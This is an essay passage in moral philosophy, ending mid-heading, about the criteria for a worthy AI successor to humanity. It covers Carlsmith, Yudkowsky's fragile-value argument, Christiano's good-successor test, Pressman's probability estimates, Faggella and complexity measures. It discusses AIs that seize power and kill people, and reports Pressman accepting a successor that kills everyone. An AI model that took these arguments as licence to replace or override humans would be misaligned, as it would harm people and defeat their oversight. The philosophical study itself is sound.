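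In *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's accusation unconvincing. Many of the people who worry most about AI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, do not object to strange minds or silicon bodies. They fear that AIs will seize power, kill people, and then fill the universe with things that nobody has reason to value. Calling this a dislike of difference ignores what they expect the AIs to do.

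But Carlsmith thinks Hanson has noticed a real and uncomfortable problem. According to some arguments about AI risk, even slightly mistaken values in a sufficiently powerful mind would ruin the future. Humans also differ in their values, so in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, from the same series, Carlsmith asks why those arguments shouldn't make us equally afraid of other people who might gain such power, or of our own great-grandchildren. Anyone who would trust neither seems to want control over everything that comes after them, which is an unattractive ambition whether or not it has anything to do with species.

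Hanson's and Carlsmith's arguments together leave the partialist with two ways to define "us". If she defines it by biology, she has to explain why she would prefer cruel and incurious human descendants to gentle machine descendants that remembered us. She can instead define it by shared culture, affection and continuity, but then she has to admit that some AIs might belong.

### The price of partiality

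Even if humans may favour their own kind, it doesn't follow that a successor would be worthless, or even worse than we are. A father who refuses to exchange his son for a kinder and cleverer boy isn't criticising the other boy. So partiality can support keeping humanity going, but it can't help us judge what should follow if humanity is going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça are interested in this second case, where everyone we might be loyal to will soon be gone. We would still prefer a civilisation of happy friends to a galaxy of paperclips, and our reason would have to be what the two successors are like.

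Partiality also gives an outsider no reason to agree with us. Panickssery accepted this in the discussion of her essay, where she wrote that she values her family more than yours but that it would be weird to say you should too. An AI that preferred AIs could say the same with as much justification, and the two sides may then be able only to bargain or fight over the planet they share. This is a smaller problem than it looks when humans are deciding whether to build a successor, because the successor doesn't yet exist to disagree. It becomes a large problem once such minds exist and want something we have.

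Common morality also limits what people may do for those they love. A mother may spend her savings on her daughter's operation when the same money would save five children abroad, but she may not take a kidney from one of the five. By the same standard, loyalty to humanity could permit us to choose not to build AIs, to keep having human children and to reserve the Earth for them, but it would not permit us to torment conscious machines for our convenience. We could still defend ourselves against machines that attacked us, but that permission doesn't depend on kinship, since people may defend themselves against relatives as well as strangers.

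Partiality is less one-sided if everyone is allowed it. Panickssery said that although people love different families, she expects them to agree in wanting everyone to have the right to prefer their own. That rule doesn't mention any species, and an AI that cared about other AIs could accept it as readily as we could. But it protects humans only as one group among others, and it would give a civilisation of machines the same claim to continue as it gives us.

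## Can the criteria be stated without mentioning humans?

A species-neutral criterion names no species and applies in the same way to all beings with the same relevant properties. A rule that lets every group prefer its own kind also names no species, but it doesn't help in choosing between possible successors. To make that choice, a defender of successor criteria needs a list of traits that would count in any being's favour. Deleting the word "human" from a criterion is easier than telling whether the criterion still depends on humans.

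### A substitution test

One way to find out is to try the criterion on somebody else.

1. Replace "human" with the name of another species, both in the criterion and in the argument for it, and see whether the argument still works.
2. Imagine aliens who have the required trait but are otherwise as unlike us as possible, and ask whether they pass.
3. Imagine a human society without the trait, and ask whether it fails.

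Hoel's Shakespeare Test does badly at the first step, because intelligent octopuses could just as well require a poet of their own species. The second step exposes hidden membership criteria, and the third shows when someone asks more of machines than of people. A society that fails the third step would be a poor heir to the future, but its members would keep their rights, and their lack of a sense of beauty would not justify killing them.

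The test reveals double standards, but an arbitrary standard can still pass it. Suppose someone requires successors to enjoy cricket. This criterion is even-handed, since aliens who love cricket would meet it and a human society that had never heard of cricket would not. It is still absurd, because nobody can explain why cricket should matter so much when chess doesn't. We therefore have to ask why each trait is worth requiring.

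Yudkowsky took something like the second step in 2009, when he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as perhaps the most important human qualities. He added that if an alien species had evolved just these three qualities, we might even want to be friends with it.

### Consciousness, company and enjoyment

Consciousness is easy to state as a criterion without mentioning humans, because people who require it of machines require it of humans too. But a preference for our own kind can return when we decide who is conscious, since nobody can observe another being's experience directly. If we accept only a brain like ours as evidence, only creatures built like us will meet the criterion, even though its wording is neutral.

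In *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2026) summarises an argument against this that he developed with Jeremy Pober. It relies on the Copernican principle that we shouldn't assume we occupy a special position without good reason. The universe is so large that many species with complex behaviour have presumably evolved in it, probably from a variety of materials. It would be strange if only the ones made of our sort of material were conscious. So consciousness is probably "substrate flexible", meaning that more than one kind of material can support it.

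Some philosophers and scientists, including Ned Block and Anil Seth, have stressed that humanlike consciousness might require our particular biology. Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that this point is too narrow, because an alien or an AI could have experiences very unlike ours. The reply seems fair, but their conclusion is modest. It depends on aliens nobody has met, and it would be true even if the only other conscious beings were made of some unfamiliar living tissue. It leaves open whether computer chips could also support consciousness, and Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about that.

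Someone can doubt that an AI running on chips feels pain without being a chauvinist. When an evolved alien cries out and nurses a wound, pain is a natural explanation. But a language model may write that it is in pain because it was trained on vast amounts of human writing, not because it feels anything.

Individuality is less clear. Alexander wants a successor to consist of many individuals, and Yudkowsky's formula requires at least two. An alien species whose bodies all shared one mind would fail this requirement, and so would humanity if everyone merged into one. A defender who objects to both is consistent, but he still has to say what is wrong with there being only one mind. He could answer that separate minds notice one another's mistakes, though a single mind might do this too by keeping several lines of thought apart. He could also answer that company is good in itself, in which case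 individuality matters because it lets minds care for one another.

The question may be less urgent than it looks. Messages between stars take years to arrive, so the parts of a mind spread over many stars would have to make their own decisions and might slowly become different minds. Some people also imagine a successor made up of many individuals from the start. Faggella's episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* presents Carlsmith's idea of a worthy successor as a whole civilisation growing wiser, with AI as tools that help people think. Such a civilisation would have many individuals, partly because it would still include humans.

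Solitary animals pose a problem for the requirement of mutual care, which otherwise seems the least provincial of all. Most octopuses live alone. Suppose that animals like them became highly intelligent, led long and happy lives, and neither harmed nor missed one another. They would fail the requirement, and so would a human society of contented hermits. The requirement treats both species alike, but many people would hesitate to condemn the hermits, which suggests that we value care partly because creatures like us suffer without it. A weaker condition, that members of the society don't disregard one another's interests, would admit the hermits and the octopuses but still exclude a society of torturers.

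In 2009 Yudkowsky guessed how likely various traits were in a species that had evolved elsewhere. He gave something like pleasure and pain a high probability, because learning from rewards and punishments is a simple mechanism for natural selection to produce. He gave the human kind of boredom a medium probability and a sense of humour a low one. For a paperclip maximiser, he rated pleasure and pain medium and the other two low. If he is right, requiring successors to feel enjoyment would admit most evolved aliens and might admit the maximiser, while requiring a sense of humour would exclude nearly everyone but us.

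### The mind that never gets bored

Boredom is the hardest of these traits to defend, and it is Yudkowsky's main example in his argument, also from 2009, that value is fragile. He means that value has several dimensions, and that losing any one of certain dimensions would make the future worthless.

He asks us to imagine a powerful mind with nearly all our values except a dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time in every part of the universe it can reach. Each replay may be wonderful, but nothing else will ever happen. In a similar example, a mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care what the feelings are about, so it constantly feels that it has made a great discovery or found its true love when it hasn't. In another, a mind makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them.

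One objection is that any intelligent agent ought to acquire something like boredom without being designed to, because an agent that always does the same thing will miss better ways of reaching its goals. Yudkowsky answers that this usefulness explains only a temporary kind of boredom. Someone who moves to a new town tries several restaurants, and the longer she plans to stay, the more of them are worth trying. If she cared only about having the best dinner, and the restaurants never changed, she would eventually stop looking and eat at the best one every night. Real people would get tired of eating there. MinibearRex's 2013 repost of *In Praise of Boredom* summarises Yudkowsky's account of how particular human boredom is. We don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but we do want to get bored with playing one level of a video game, and changing the shade of the pixels doesn't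 make it a new game.

Critics have a better objection. If many powerful agents compete, each has to keep exploring because its rivals keep changing the conditions in which it works. Yudkowsky's monotonous future requires one mind, or a group with a single aim, to win so completely that it has nothing left to learn. He expected AI to produce such a winner, but anyone who doesn't expect this can accept his example and still think the danger is small.

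Yudkowsky's general conclusion seems to break the rule against mentioning a species. He says a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits its values, in detail, from human morality. That is hard to reconcile with his friendly aliens, whose sympathy, boredom and consciousness would owe nothing to us. The two claims are consistent if the first is a prediction. An AI built on Earth has nobody else to get such values from, and he thinks they are too intricate to arise by accident. On this reading, human ancestry matters because it is the only way he expects these values to reach our successors, not because it makes them good.

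Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had then been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that the path to our values naturally looks fortunate to us because we judge it by those values. This is a good answer, but an alien whose values came from a different path and left out boredom could give it too, and would think itself equally fortunate.

### Who else would welcome strange minds?

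People often respond to arguments like Yudkowsky's by asking what is so special about human values. The question irritates Soares, who would welcome a future full of strange minds. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares (2023) distinguishes narrow desires from broad ones. He has no wish to pass on to an AI his narrow desires, such as his preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate. He does want AI to share his broad ones, such as the wish that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that aliens should get whatever satisfies aliens.

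However, the broad desires are human too. Soares says that the dream of a universe with room for everyone is "written in our hearts" and not "in the stars". A value that concerns everyone can still be held by only a few kinds of mind. For example, we may be fond of an alien ant-queen and hope that she gets what she wants, but this doesn't make her fond of us.

Tolerance is itself a human standard, which matters for people who would let any sufficiently clever AI take over because they don't want to impose human standards. If the AI doesn't share their tolerance, the universe may end up with no place for humans or ant-queens, and the tolerant person will have given up what he cared about most. A critic can still ask whether the AI would be a good successor, but he can't treat refusing to ask as neutral.

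In the discussion under the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted the literal claim but thought Soares had misunderstood his opponents. By Christiano's account, people such as Hanson and Sutton can agree that humans would do better if human wishes decided everything. They deny that we should make enormous sacrifices for this, or keep AI systems as servants forever, since we wouldn't want that if our positions were reversed. They also point out that we have benefited from our ancestors' failure to fix their values permanently. And they think stories about paperclips are persuasive because they unrealistically assume that whatever an AI wanted would be sterile and dull.

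Other readers doubted that broad values would be as hard to produce as Soares thinks. Humans may have learned to care about others because they evolved in groups where helping others benefited the helper, so AI systems trained to work with many others might learn something similar. If advanced AI consisted of many parts that had to bargain with one another, this might happen without anyone aiming for it. It is also possible that AI systems would not learn to care about others in these ways. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* leaves open how hard such values are to produce, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, which looks back on the exchange between Soares and Christiano, treats the disagreement as unresolved.

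### Aliens, children and companies

In 2018, Christiano asked which AI systems we should be glad to see inherit the universe even if they didn't want what we want. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. He counts an unaligned AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. This standard is demanding, because if extinction scores 0, an aligned AI scores 1 and nothing else matters, a good successor has to score at least 0.9.

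Christiano first warns against being too generous. People who think of AI systems as our children tend to assume we should be happy with whatever they choose to do. He thinks it is just as accurate to compare AI systems to the companies we create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy, endlessly pursuing some strange descendant of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. He also separates what an AI is from what it wants. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still have aims that would make a terrible future. For the long run he thinks the aims matter more, because they determine what fills the universe. It will be tempting to confuse the two, since developers will soon be able to make an AI that is much better at seeming lovable than at being good.

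But Christiano also rejects the view that no unaligned AI would be an acceptable successor, and he compares AI with alien civilisations. He thinks the people of Earth shouldn't cheat the people of Alpha Centauri, for the same reasons that one country shouldn't cheat another. If the only alternative to an alien successor were a serious risk that nobody inherits the world, a good citizen of the cosmos might let the alien have it, hoping that others in our position would do the same. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we do, so that we could just as easily have been in its place, but a real AI would probably differ from us in ways that make this untrue.

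To see what would preserve it, he describes a scheme that he admits is completely insane. We could simulate the evolution of life until it produced a civilisation a little less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and let them run it. If every civilisation did this instead of taking a 10 per cent risk of extinction, they would in effect swap worlds. Selfish civilisations could exploit the scheme by accepting a new world without giving up their own. So before letting a civilisation out of its simulation, we would test whether it would make the same offer to others.

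That condition passes the substitution test unusually well. Any species could apply it to any other, and it would exclude humans who weren't prepared to make the offer. It doesn't require a successor to have any particular music, body or ancestry. Christiano also doubts that small physical details matter much, and asks whether life in the simulation would be worth less if its planets were 10 per cent smaller. The idea is completely impractical, but it shows that an acceptable successor can be defined by how it would treat others in its position, without describing a human.

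One reader objected that Christiano trusts the simulated civilisation only because he expects it to turn out roughly like us, which would make it aligned. The disagreement is partly about words, since Christiano uses "aligned" for an AI that tries to do what its operators want, and a free civilisation wouldn't be trying to do that. But the reader is right that we need some confidence in its values. We don't know whether evolution produces kindness often or very rarely, because we have only examined one planet.

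Christiano would much rather build an aligned AI, because that leaves people time to think before they do anything irreversible. An unaligned successor was his plan B. He guessed that it might recover a quarter of the value we would otherwise lose by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or to over 90 per cent.

### Putting numbers on a list

John David Pressman, who writes about AI and builds AI agents, has tried to estimate how likely AI successors are to meet a list of this kind. He begins with Yudkowsky's formula about conscious beings who care about each other and have fun, then adds conditions from the fragility argument. These are his factors, with his main reason for each:

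- Consciousness, 0.8. Language models already seem to have some awareness of themselves, though he isn't sure that they feel anything.
- The existence of more than one mind, 0.9. Hardly anybody plans to run a single giant AI, and distance would divide one anyway.
- Care for one another, 0.99. Minds that want fun would want to have it together, and a shared game works only if the players pay some attention to whether the others enjoy it.
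- Boredom, 0.9. Systems that predict what comes next from what came before tend to get stuck repeating themselves, so a working agent needs some way to break out of loops.
- Avoiding wireheading, 0.8. Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for. Developers meet milder versions of the problem early, so he expects them to have to solve it before they can build capable general agents.
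- Active learning, 0.9. The most successful agents so far already look for new things to learn.

The calculation is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46. Pressman calls this basically a coin flip, then lowers it to about a third because the list is incomplete. He also gives a probability of 0.5 that the successors would feel that they had free will, but leaves it out of the product because he doesn't think a good future needs it. Including it would cut the result to 0.23, so disagreement about what belongs on the list can matter as much as disagreement about the facts.

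He wants the number so that he can compare risks. Suppose that pausing AI for thirty years carried a 15 per cent risk of a nuclear war that permanently ended industrial civilisation, and that going ahead carried a 10 per cent risk of a successor that killed everyone and then built a future 70 per cent as good as ours would have been. He calls the killing an atrocity but would still choose the second risk, unless the successor were a paperclip maximiser. Even the 70 per cent successor would fail Christiano's standard, which sets the threshold at 90 per cent.

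Readers objected that we can multiply these probabilities only if the traits are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having the others. One training process would shape all six, so the traits probably aren't independent. If the failures coincided as much as possible, a successor would have all six traits with a probability of 0.8, the lowest single figure on the list. If no two failures coincided, we would add their probabilities (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.71), which leaves 0.29. So Pressman's six figures are compatible with anything from 0.29 to 0.8. The product would also be correct if he meant each figure to assume that the earlier conditions were met. He seems to do this for care, since he first asks whether there would be anybody to care about, but he doesn't say so for the rest.

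The assumption distorts his other calculation much more. To estimate the chance of a classic paperclip maximiser, where nothing of value remains, Pressman multiplies the six chances of failure and gets about 0.0000004. If the failures tended to occur together, the chance of losing all six traits could be as high as 0.01, which is 25,000 times greater.

This calculation also counts a future as worthless only if every trait is missing. Yudkowsky argued that losing one may be enough. If that were true of each trait on the list, Pressman's figures would imply a 0.54 probability that a successor would produce a nearly worthless future. Neither treatment looks right for the whole list, because the traits contribute to a future's value in different ways. If nobody is conscious, it is hard to see what value boredom or learning would have. If a civilisation of happy friends stops learning, it loses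 something but keeps its happiness and friendship. A better estimate would have to specify which traits the others depend on, which is a judgement about value that can't be derived from probabilities.

A useful criterion would also have to cover whether a trait was there at the start and whether it would last. One reader pointed out that a successor could be conscious when it took over and later remove its own consciousness because it didn't value being conscious. Pressman advises readers to take his numbers seriously but not literally, though the second probably deserves less weight than that.

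### Narrow words and broad words

Another reader raised an objection that better arithmetic can't answer. A paperclip maximiser could be aware of itself, spread across many cooperating bodies, have a mechanism for breaking out of loops and keep learning. It would then have most of what is on Pressman's list and still make nothing but paperclips.

It does so well because the traits are loosely worded. Yudkowsky's "boredom" is a lasting wish for new experience, whereas Pressman's 0.9 is mainly the probability that an agent will have some mechanism to stop it repeating itself, and he admits that we wouldn't value every version. "Care" can mean love or the attention a company pays to its delivery vans. In general, the more loosely we describe a trait, the more likely a successor is to have it and the less we learn from its presence.

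Art, from Alexander's list, shows the problem most clearly. The table applies three wordings of the art criterion to three candidates: uploaded humans (human minds copied into computers); a species of conscious, mutually caring aliens who have no music or pictures but arrange scents to please their friends; and a solitary conscious paperclip maximiser.

| What "art" means | Uploaded humans | Aliens without music | Conscious paperclip maximiser |
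|---|---|---|---|
| Human art, such as music and painting | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Making things for others to appreciate | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Making things valued for their own sake | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The narrow wording excludes the aliens for having the wrong senses. It also fails the first step of the substitution test, because the aliens could demand arrangements of scent and exclude Mozart. The broad wording mentions nothing human, but the maximiser satisfies it perfectly, because it values paperclips for their own sake, as a sculptor may value a statue.

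The middle wording gives the verdicts most people want, which ought to make us suspicious. If we chose it because it admits the aliens and excludes the paperclip maximiser, we had already decided which candidates we liked, and the criterion only restates that decision. We need a reason for it that doesn't depend on which candidates it admits. One possible reason is that art lets one mind give another an experience it would never have had alone. That reason would favour the middle wording even if nobody had thought of the maximiser.

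Anyone who adopts this reason also has to accept its inconvenient implications. A painter who burns every canvas before anybody sees it would fail, while a community of conscious machines that made paperclips for one another and enjoyed their design would pass. Someone who still wants to exclude that community should be able to name what it lacks. The answer might be variety, but human cultures have made small variations on the teacup for centuries. If they can't name anything, they may just find paperclips ridiculous. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the stock image of AIs making paperclips does a lot to persuade people that unaligned AI would be worthless, and cites a Twitter poll in support. Such a poll is weak evidence, but the suspicion is reasonable because the usual example is a paperclip rather than something people already admire, such as a symphony.

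A complete list of criteria handles the problem better than any single criterion. The solitary maximiser passes the broad test for art but fails a test for mutual care, so a defender can define one term broadly if he defines another strictly, but he can't define them all broadly. A commenter on *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* wondered whether even "taking interests of all sentient beings into account" might be too human-centred. Perhaps it is, but if we stop requiring sentience, we need something else that could make a being's interests matter, and if we keep widening the criteria, we will eventually approve of every successor. Some advocates of succession would drop such terms and use a measurable quantity, such as complexity.

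### Which humans?

Carlsmith doubts that the humans who write the list agree with one another, and boredom is one of his examples. Several of his friends think that repeating the best possible experience for ever would be fine, or that a perfect life inside an experience machine would be no worse for being unreal. He also knows people who are much less sure than Yudkowsky that moral importance depends on consciousness. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky says, and these people would keep their views after careful thought, then they are in effect paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards, even though they are human.

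The worry arises because two goals that lead to the same actions in ordinary life can lead to completely different ones when somebody pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith borrows Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track and then end up in opposite corners of the map. Giving to charity is good under almost every system. But a classical utilitarian who could rearrange the galaxies might fill them with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, might prefer them empty. Even classical utilitarians could split into factions that disagree slightly about what perfect happiness is, and each might see the others' universe as a waste.

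Carlsmith calls the idea that everyone would agree after enough reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans are more like each other in their bodies, genes and ways of growing up than any AI is like us, but it takes a further argument to show that this is enough to make us agree. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we should fear everyone, because he thinks a great many people would make a future far better than paperclips, and he questions whether anyone will be able to push a single set of values so far.

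This makes "human values" a difficult standard for judging successors. If small differences in values ruin the future, then most humans would consider most futures shaped by other humans ruined, and requiring a successor to share human values doesn't specify which ones. If small differences are tolerable, a successor could differ from us somewhat and still do well, whether its ancestors were people or programs. How much difference we can tolerate in one another is at least a clue to how much we could tolerate in an AI. It doesn't show that any particular AI would fall within that range, and a carelessly trained one might fall far outside it.

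Humans disagree about boredom. Yudkowsky's example is so bleak partly because one mind uses the whole universe for one experience and leaves no room for anyone who wants something else. If some inhabitants of the future chose to relive a perfect afternoon forever while others went exploring, Carlsmith's friends could be content, and Yudkowsky would still have most of what he wanted. A criterion that required room for both ways of living would demand less of each mind than requiring boredom, and an alien that never got bored could meet it.

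## Do complexity, intelligence and welfare make more neutral criteria?

Lists of traits such as mutual care and boredom start from things people like about human life, even when they are worded broadly. Some advocates of succession instead want to start from the powers of living things, the flow of energy or the amount of structure in the universe, none of which refers to a particular species. Utilitarians usually start from welfare, which doesn't either, and count it equally wherever it occurs.

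### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella defines a worthy successor as a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide "the future path of life itself" in humanity's place. He discussed two requirements with the journalist Robert Wright in *AI After Us* (2026). The successor must be conscious, and it must be "autopoietic", or self-creating, which means that it keeps developing new powers. He calls these powers "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. Potentia includes anything that helps a living thing persist, such as a tortoise's shell, eyesight, language or physics. Evolution has been adding such powers for billions of years, and Faggella wants this to continue after us.

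Faggella uses the phrase "eternal hominid kingdom" for a future in which humans or something like them stay in charge for ever. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that human happiness, love and meaning are small compared with what may be possible. In *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, he interviews the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, who similarly regards humanity as one expression of a much larger creative process rather than the centre of value.

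The history of life gives this view some support. If fish had set the criteria for their successors 400 million years ago, they might have insisted on gills and plenty of plankton, and nothing we care about would have existed. We could be making the same mistake. But we approve of what followed the fish partly because it includes us. The example makes it plausible that there are goods we can't imagine, but it doesn't show that growing power leads to them. The power to persist can come from things that aren't good, such as a tapeworm's adaptations or the nerve gas that has helped some governments survive.

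Faggella's pair of traits therefore depends heavily on consciousness. Without that requirement, an unconscious paperclip maximiser that kept inventing new ways to survive would qualify. A conscious maximiser might still qualify, although Faggella could fairly answer that it would stop exploring once it had found the best way to make paperclips. Many people who don't share Faggella's view of growth would welcome some successors that the second trait excludes, such as a civilisation of happy, conscious minds that had learned enough to be safe and comfortable and wanted to stay as it was.

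### The aims of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, the movement Verdon founded, takes its aims from thermodynamics. Energy never disappears, but over time less of it can do useful work. Physicists call the usable part free energy. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. Air spread through a room has more entropy than air squeezed into one corner, because its molecules can be arranged in far more ways.

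The physicist Jeremy England suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to settle into forms that are good at absorbing the energy and releasing it as heat, and that this may help to explain life. Verdon infers from this that the universe favours civilisations that capture more and more free energy, and he wants us to help them grow. He has no special loyalty to biological bodies, so by his standard a machine civilisation would be as good as ours, or better if it captured more energy.

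England's proposal is a hypothesis about how matter behaves, not a recommendation. Increasing entropy would also be a strange aim, because the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls, so the entropy of the universe will rise whether we build a galactic civilisation or die out. We could only affect how fast it rises, and burning down a forest would raise it faster than founding a university.

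Accelerationists can correctly reply that a civilisation spread across the galaxy would eventually use far more energy than any forest fire, but by this measure the two differ only in scale. If a lifeless chemical reaction could spread just as far and release just as much heat, most accelerationists would presumably be disappointed, since they say they want more intelligence and life. Energy use would then be a means to those things, or a rough sign of them, and we would still need to know what makes them good.

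### Zeros, noise and pi

People who value complexity have to say what they mean by it, and computer science offers several definitions. All of them apply to strings of binary digits, which can describe anything from a photograph to a genome.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Using a different programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount, however long the string is. Entropy, which can also be defined for strings, measures how unpredictable the digits are on average, so a fair coin produces one bit per toss and a coin that always lands on heads produces none.

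The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a third measure, logical depth, in 1988. *Defining Complexity*, a critical commentary on Bennett, describes it simply as the time a universal computer needs to run the shortest program for the object. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) explains that Bennett's full definition also allows slightly longer programs. This makes sense because a program with a few extra digits might run a thousand times faster, in which case the object would not really be hard to make.

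We can compare the measures on three strings, each a million binary digits long.

The first string is a million zeros. Its shortest program is tiny, because it only has to print a zero a million times, and the number one million can be written in 20 binary digits. The program finishes about as quickly as a computer can print the string.

The second string comes from a million tosses of a fair coin. It almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible strings of this length, but fewer than 2<sup>999,990</sup> programs that are at least 11 digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has such a program. For nearly all the others, the best method is a program that contains the whole string and prints it, which runs in hardly any time.

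The third string is the first million binary digits of pi. Zeros and ones occur about equally often, and someone who didn't recognise the digits could easily mistake them for coin tosses. But a short program can compute them from a formula for pi, though running it takes a great many steps of arithmetic.

| String | Length of shortest program | Entropy, judged from digit frequencies | Logical depth |
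|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | 0 bits per digit | Very low |
| A million random digits | About a million digits | About 1 bit per digit | Very low |
| A million digits of pi | Short | About 1 bit per digit | Higher |

Someone who valued Kolmogorov complexity would have to prefer the coin tosses to pi, and a hard disk full of random data to one full of novels. Logical depth avoids this problem. In a summary reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Bennett observes that a random sequence, a row of zeros, a crystal and a gas all seem trivial, whereas the human body and the digits of pi contain evidence of a long causal history. Pi is a modest example, though, because a laptop can compute a million of its binary digits in under a second, while evolution took billions of years to produce the human body.

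### Organised complexity as a value

Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, use logical depth to describe the history of the universe. They treat evolution as a computation with a memory, in which each generation builds on results stored by earlier ones. Language, writing, culture and science continue the computation and speed it up. In *Universal Ethics*, a 2019 book chapter, they propose organised complexity as an intrinsic value. They want an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including machines and extraterrestrials, and they derive duties to preserve, increase and promote organised complexity.

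The duty to preserve is the most attractive part of the theory, because deep objects are hard to replace. Bennett proved a slow-growth law, under which no deterministic process can quickly turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a random process is very unlikely to. If an AI melted down the Earth to make paperclips, it couldn't quickly replace the rainforests, the languages or us. An AI that accepted this ethics would therefore have a reason to leave us alone even if it had no affection for us.

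Depth protects humans less than it seems to, because a pattern has depth whether or not anybody is living it. An AI could scan every human, store the data safely and then kill the originals, and very little depth would be lost. Delahaye and Vidal could answer that living people, unlike stored ones, go on creating organised complexity. But the AI might create it faster with our land and energy, and the duty to increase complexity would then be a reason against keeping us alive.

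Depth can also come from cruel or pointless activity. A long history of ingenious torture would be deep, and the output of a simple program might be too. In the cellular automaton rule 30, a computer fills in a row of black and white cells, then sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the three nearest cells in the row above. *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (2018) treats such automata as logically deep, along with living organisms and human mathematics. Nobody has proved that rule 30 has no shortcut for computing later rows, but if it has none, a planet covered in memory chips that recorded trillions of its rows could be deeper than a rainforest.

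Another problem is that no program can calculate the logical depth of every object, so nobody could use it to rank a list of possible successors. Delahaye and two colleagues have estimated the depth of images by compressing them and timing how long a computer takes to restore them, but nobody can do this with a civilisation that doesn't exist yet. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* adds that some highly organised objects may not be deep at all. A dictionary could be an example, since it pairs thousands of words with meanings that no formula could predict, so a computer can only list them.

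*Defining Complexity* makes the more basic point that complexity and function are different, and that a definition of one shouldn't include the other. The same is surely true of complexity and value, since a heart that pumps is better for its owner than an equally complex heart that doesn't.

### The forest successionist

The blogger L Rudolf L attacks the whole approach in a 2026 series on successionism. He points out that each of these measures peaks in some absurd world. Kolmogorov complexity is greatest when everything is random, and entropy when everything is a dispersed cloud of gas. People who notice this sometimes switch to negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, but negentropy is greatest when everything sits motionless at absolute zero. He doesn't discuss logical depth, but the planet of memory chips would be a fair equivalent for that measure.

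L Rudolf L thinks intelligence seems a safer choice only because we can't define it mathematically, and he predicts that a definition would turn out to have an equally silly maximum. But the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a definition in 2007. They score an agent by how much reward it can earn in every computable environment. An environment with Kolmogorov complexity K gets a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, so success in simple environments counts for more. The best possible agent by this definition is AIXI, a theoretical design of Hutter's that no real computer could run. AIXI would pursue whatever it was rewarded for, including making paperclips, and the definition doesn't require it to feel anything. L Rudolf L's prediction about the maximum therefore looks right.

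L Rudolf L illustrates the problem with a story in which a "forest successionist" approaches you on a walk in the woods. The successionist says that your forest is nothing compared with the much more forest-like one he could build from plastic plants and drones. You say that you like real plants, and when he asks why, you mention that they grow, smell nice, shelter insects and rustle in the wind. He replies that advanced plastic plants could have more of all these properties, and that by refusing them you are depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants". L Rudolf L thinks people argue for AI successors in the same way. He asks whether you could define love or happiness so exactly that an AI could increase whatever you had specified, discard everything else, and lose nothing of value.

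Several readers took the forest successionist's side, or a version of it. One said that a forest of plastic is obviously worse and that L Rudolf L hadn't tried to imagine a better one. He pointed out that loggers have felled 96 per cent of the old-growth redwood forests on the American west coast and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut, so most Americans have never seen their local forest as it used to be. He said he would love a forest with redwood-sized trees that hold soil and animals high in their branches, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and bears that never attack anyone. He values variety, so he wouldn't replace every forest with it, but he would happily replace some poor ones. He similarly imagined someone who comes to know a compassionate and poetic AI and prefers it as a descendant to any children they might have had.

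One can want a better successor without wanting the maximum of anything. L Rudolf L's argument counts against increasing any single quantity without limit, including human happiness. It doesn't count against someone who would welcome a particular civilisation of AIs because it was wise, affectionate and full of interest. But that person is again judging by a list of traits, which lacks the precision that made complexity an attractive criterion.

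His forest also has handholds for climbing and no ticks or mosquitoes. He designed it for human visitors, which is reasonable, since they are the ones who will walk in it. An AI civilisation that replaced us would have no human visitors, so we would have to ask how good it was for the beings who lived there.

L Rudolf L complains that Faggella avoids absurd maxima only by inventing a word, "potentia", that is too vague to have a maximum. Another reader defends the word, taking it to mean "the complexification of life that respects the underlying individuality of humans". He thinks the important question is what sort of process should govern the future, such as a democracy or a dictatorship, rather than whether humans or AIs should be in charge. His version is more appealing than endless growth, but he admits that he can't speak for Faggella, and it is safer mainly because it includes respect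 for human individuality.

A defender of complexity could also require only a minimum level of it in any successor, rather than trying to maximise it. That would make sense, since no very simple thing could have a rich life. But the planet of memory chips would still meet that minimum.

### Where humans might rank

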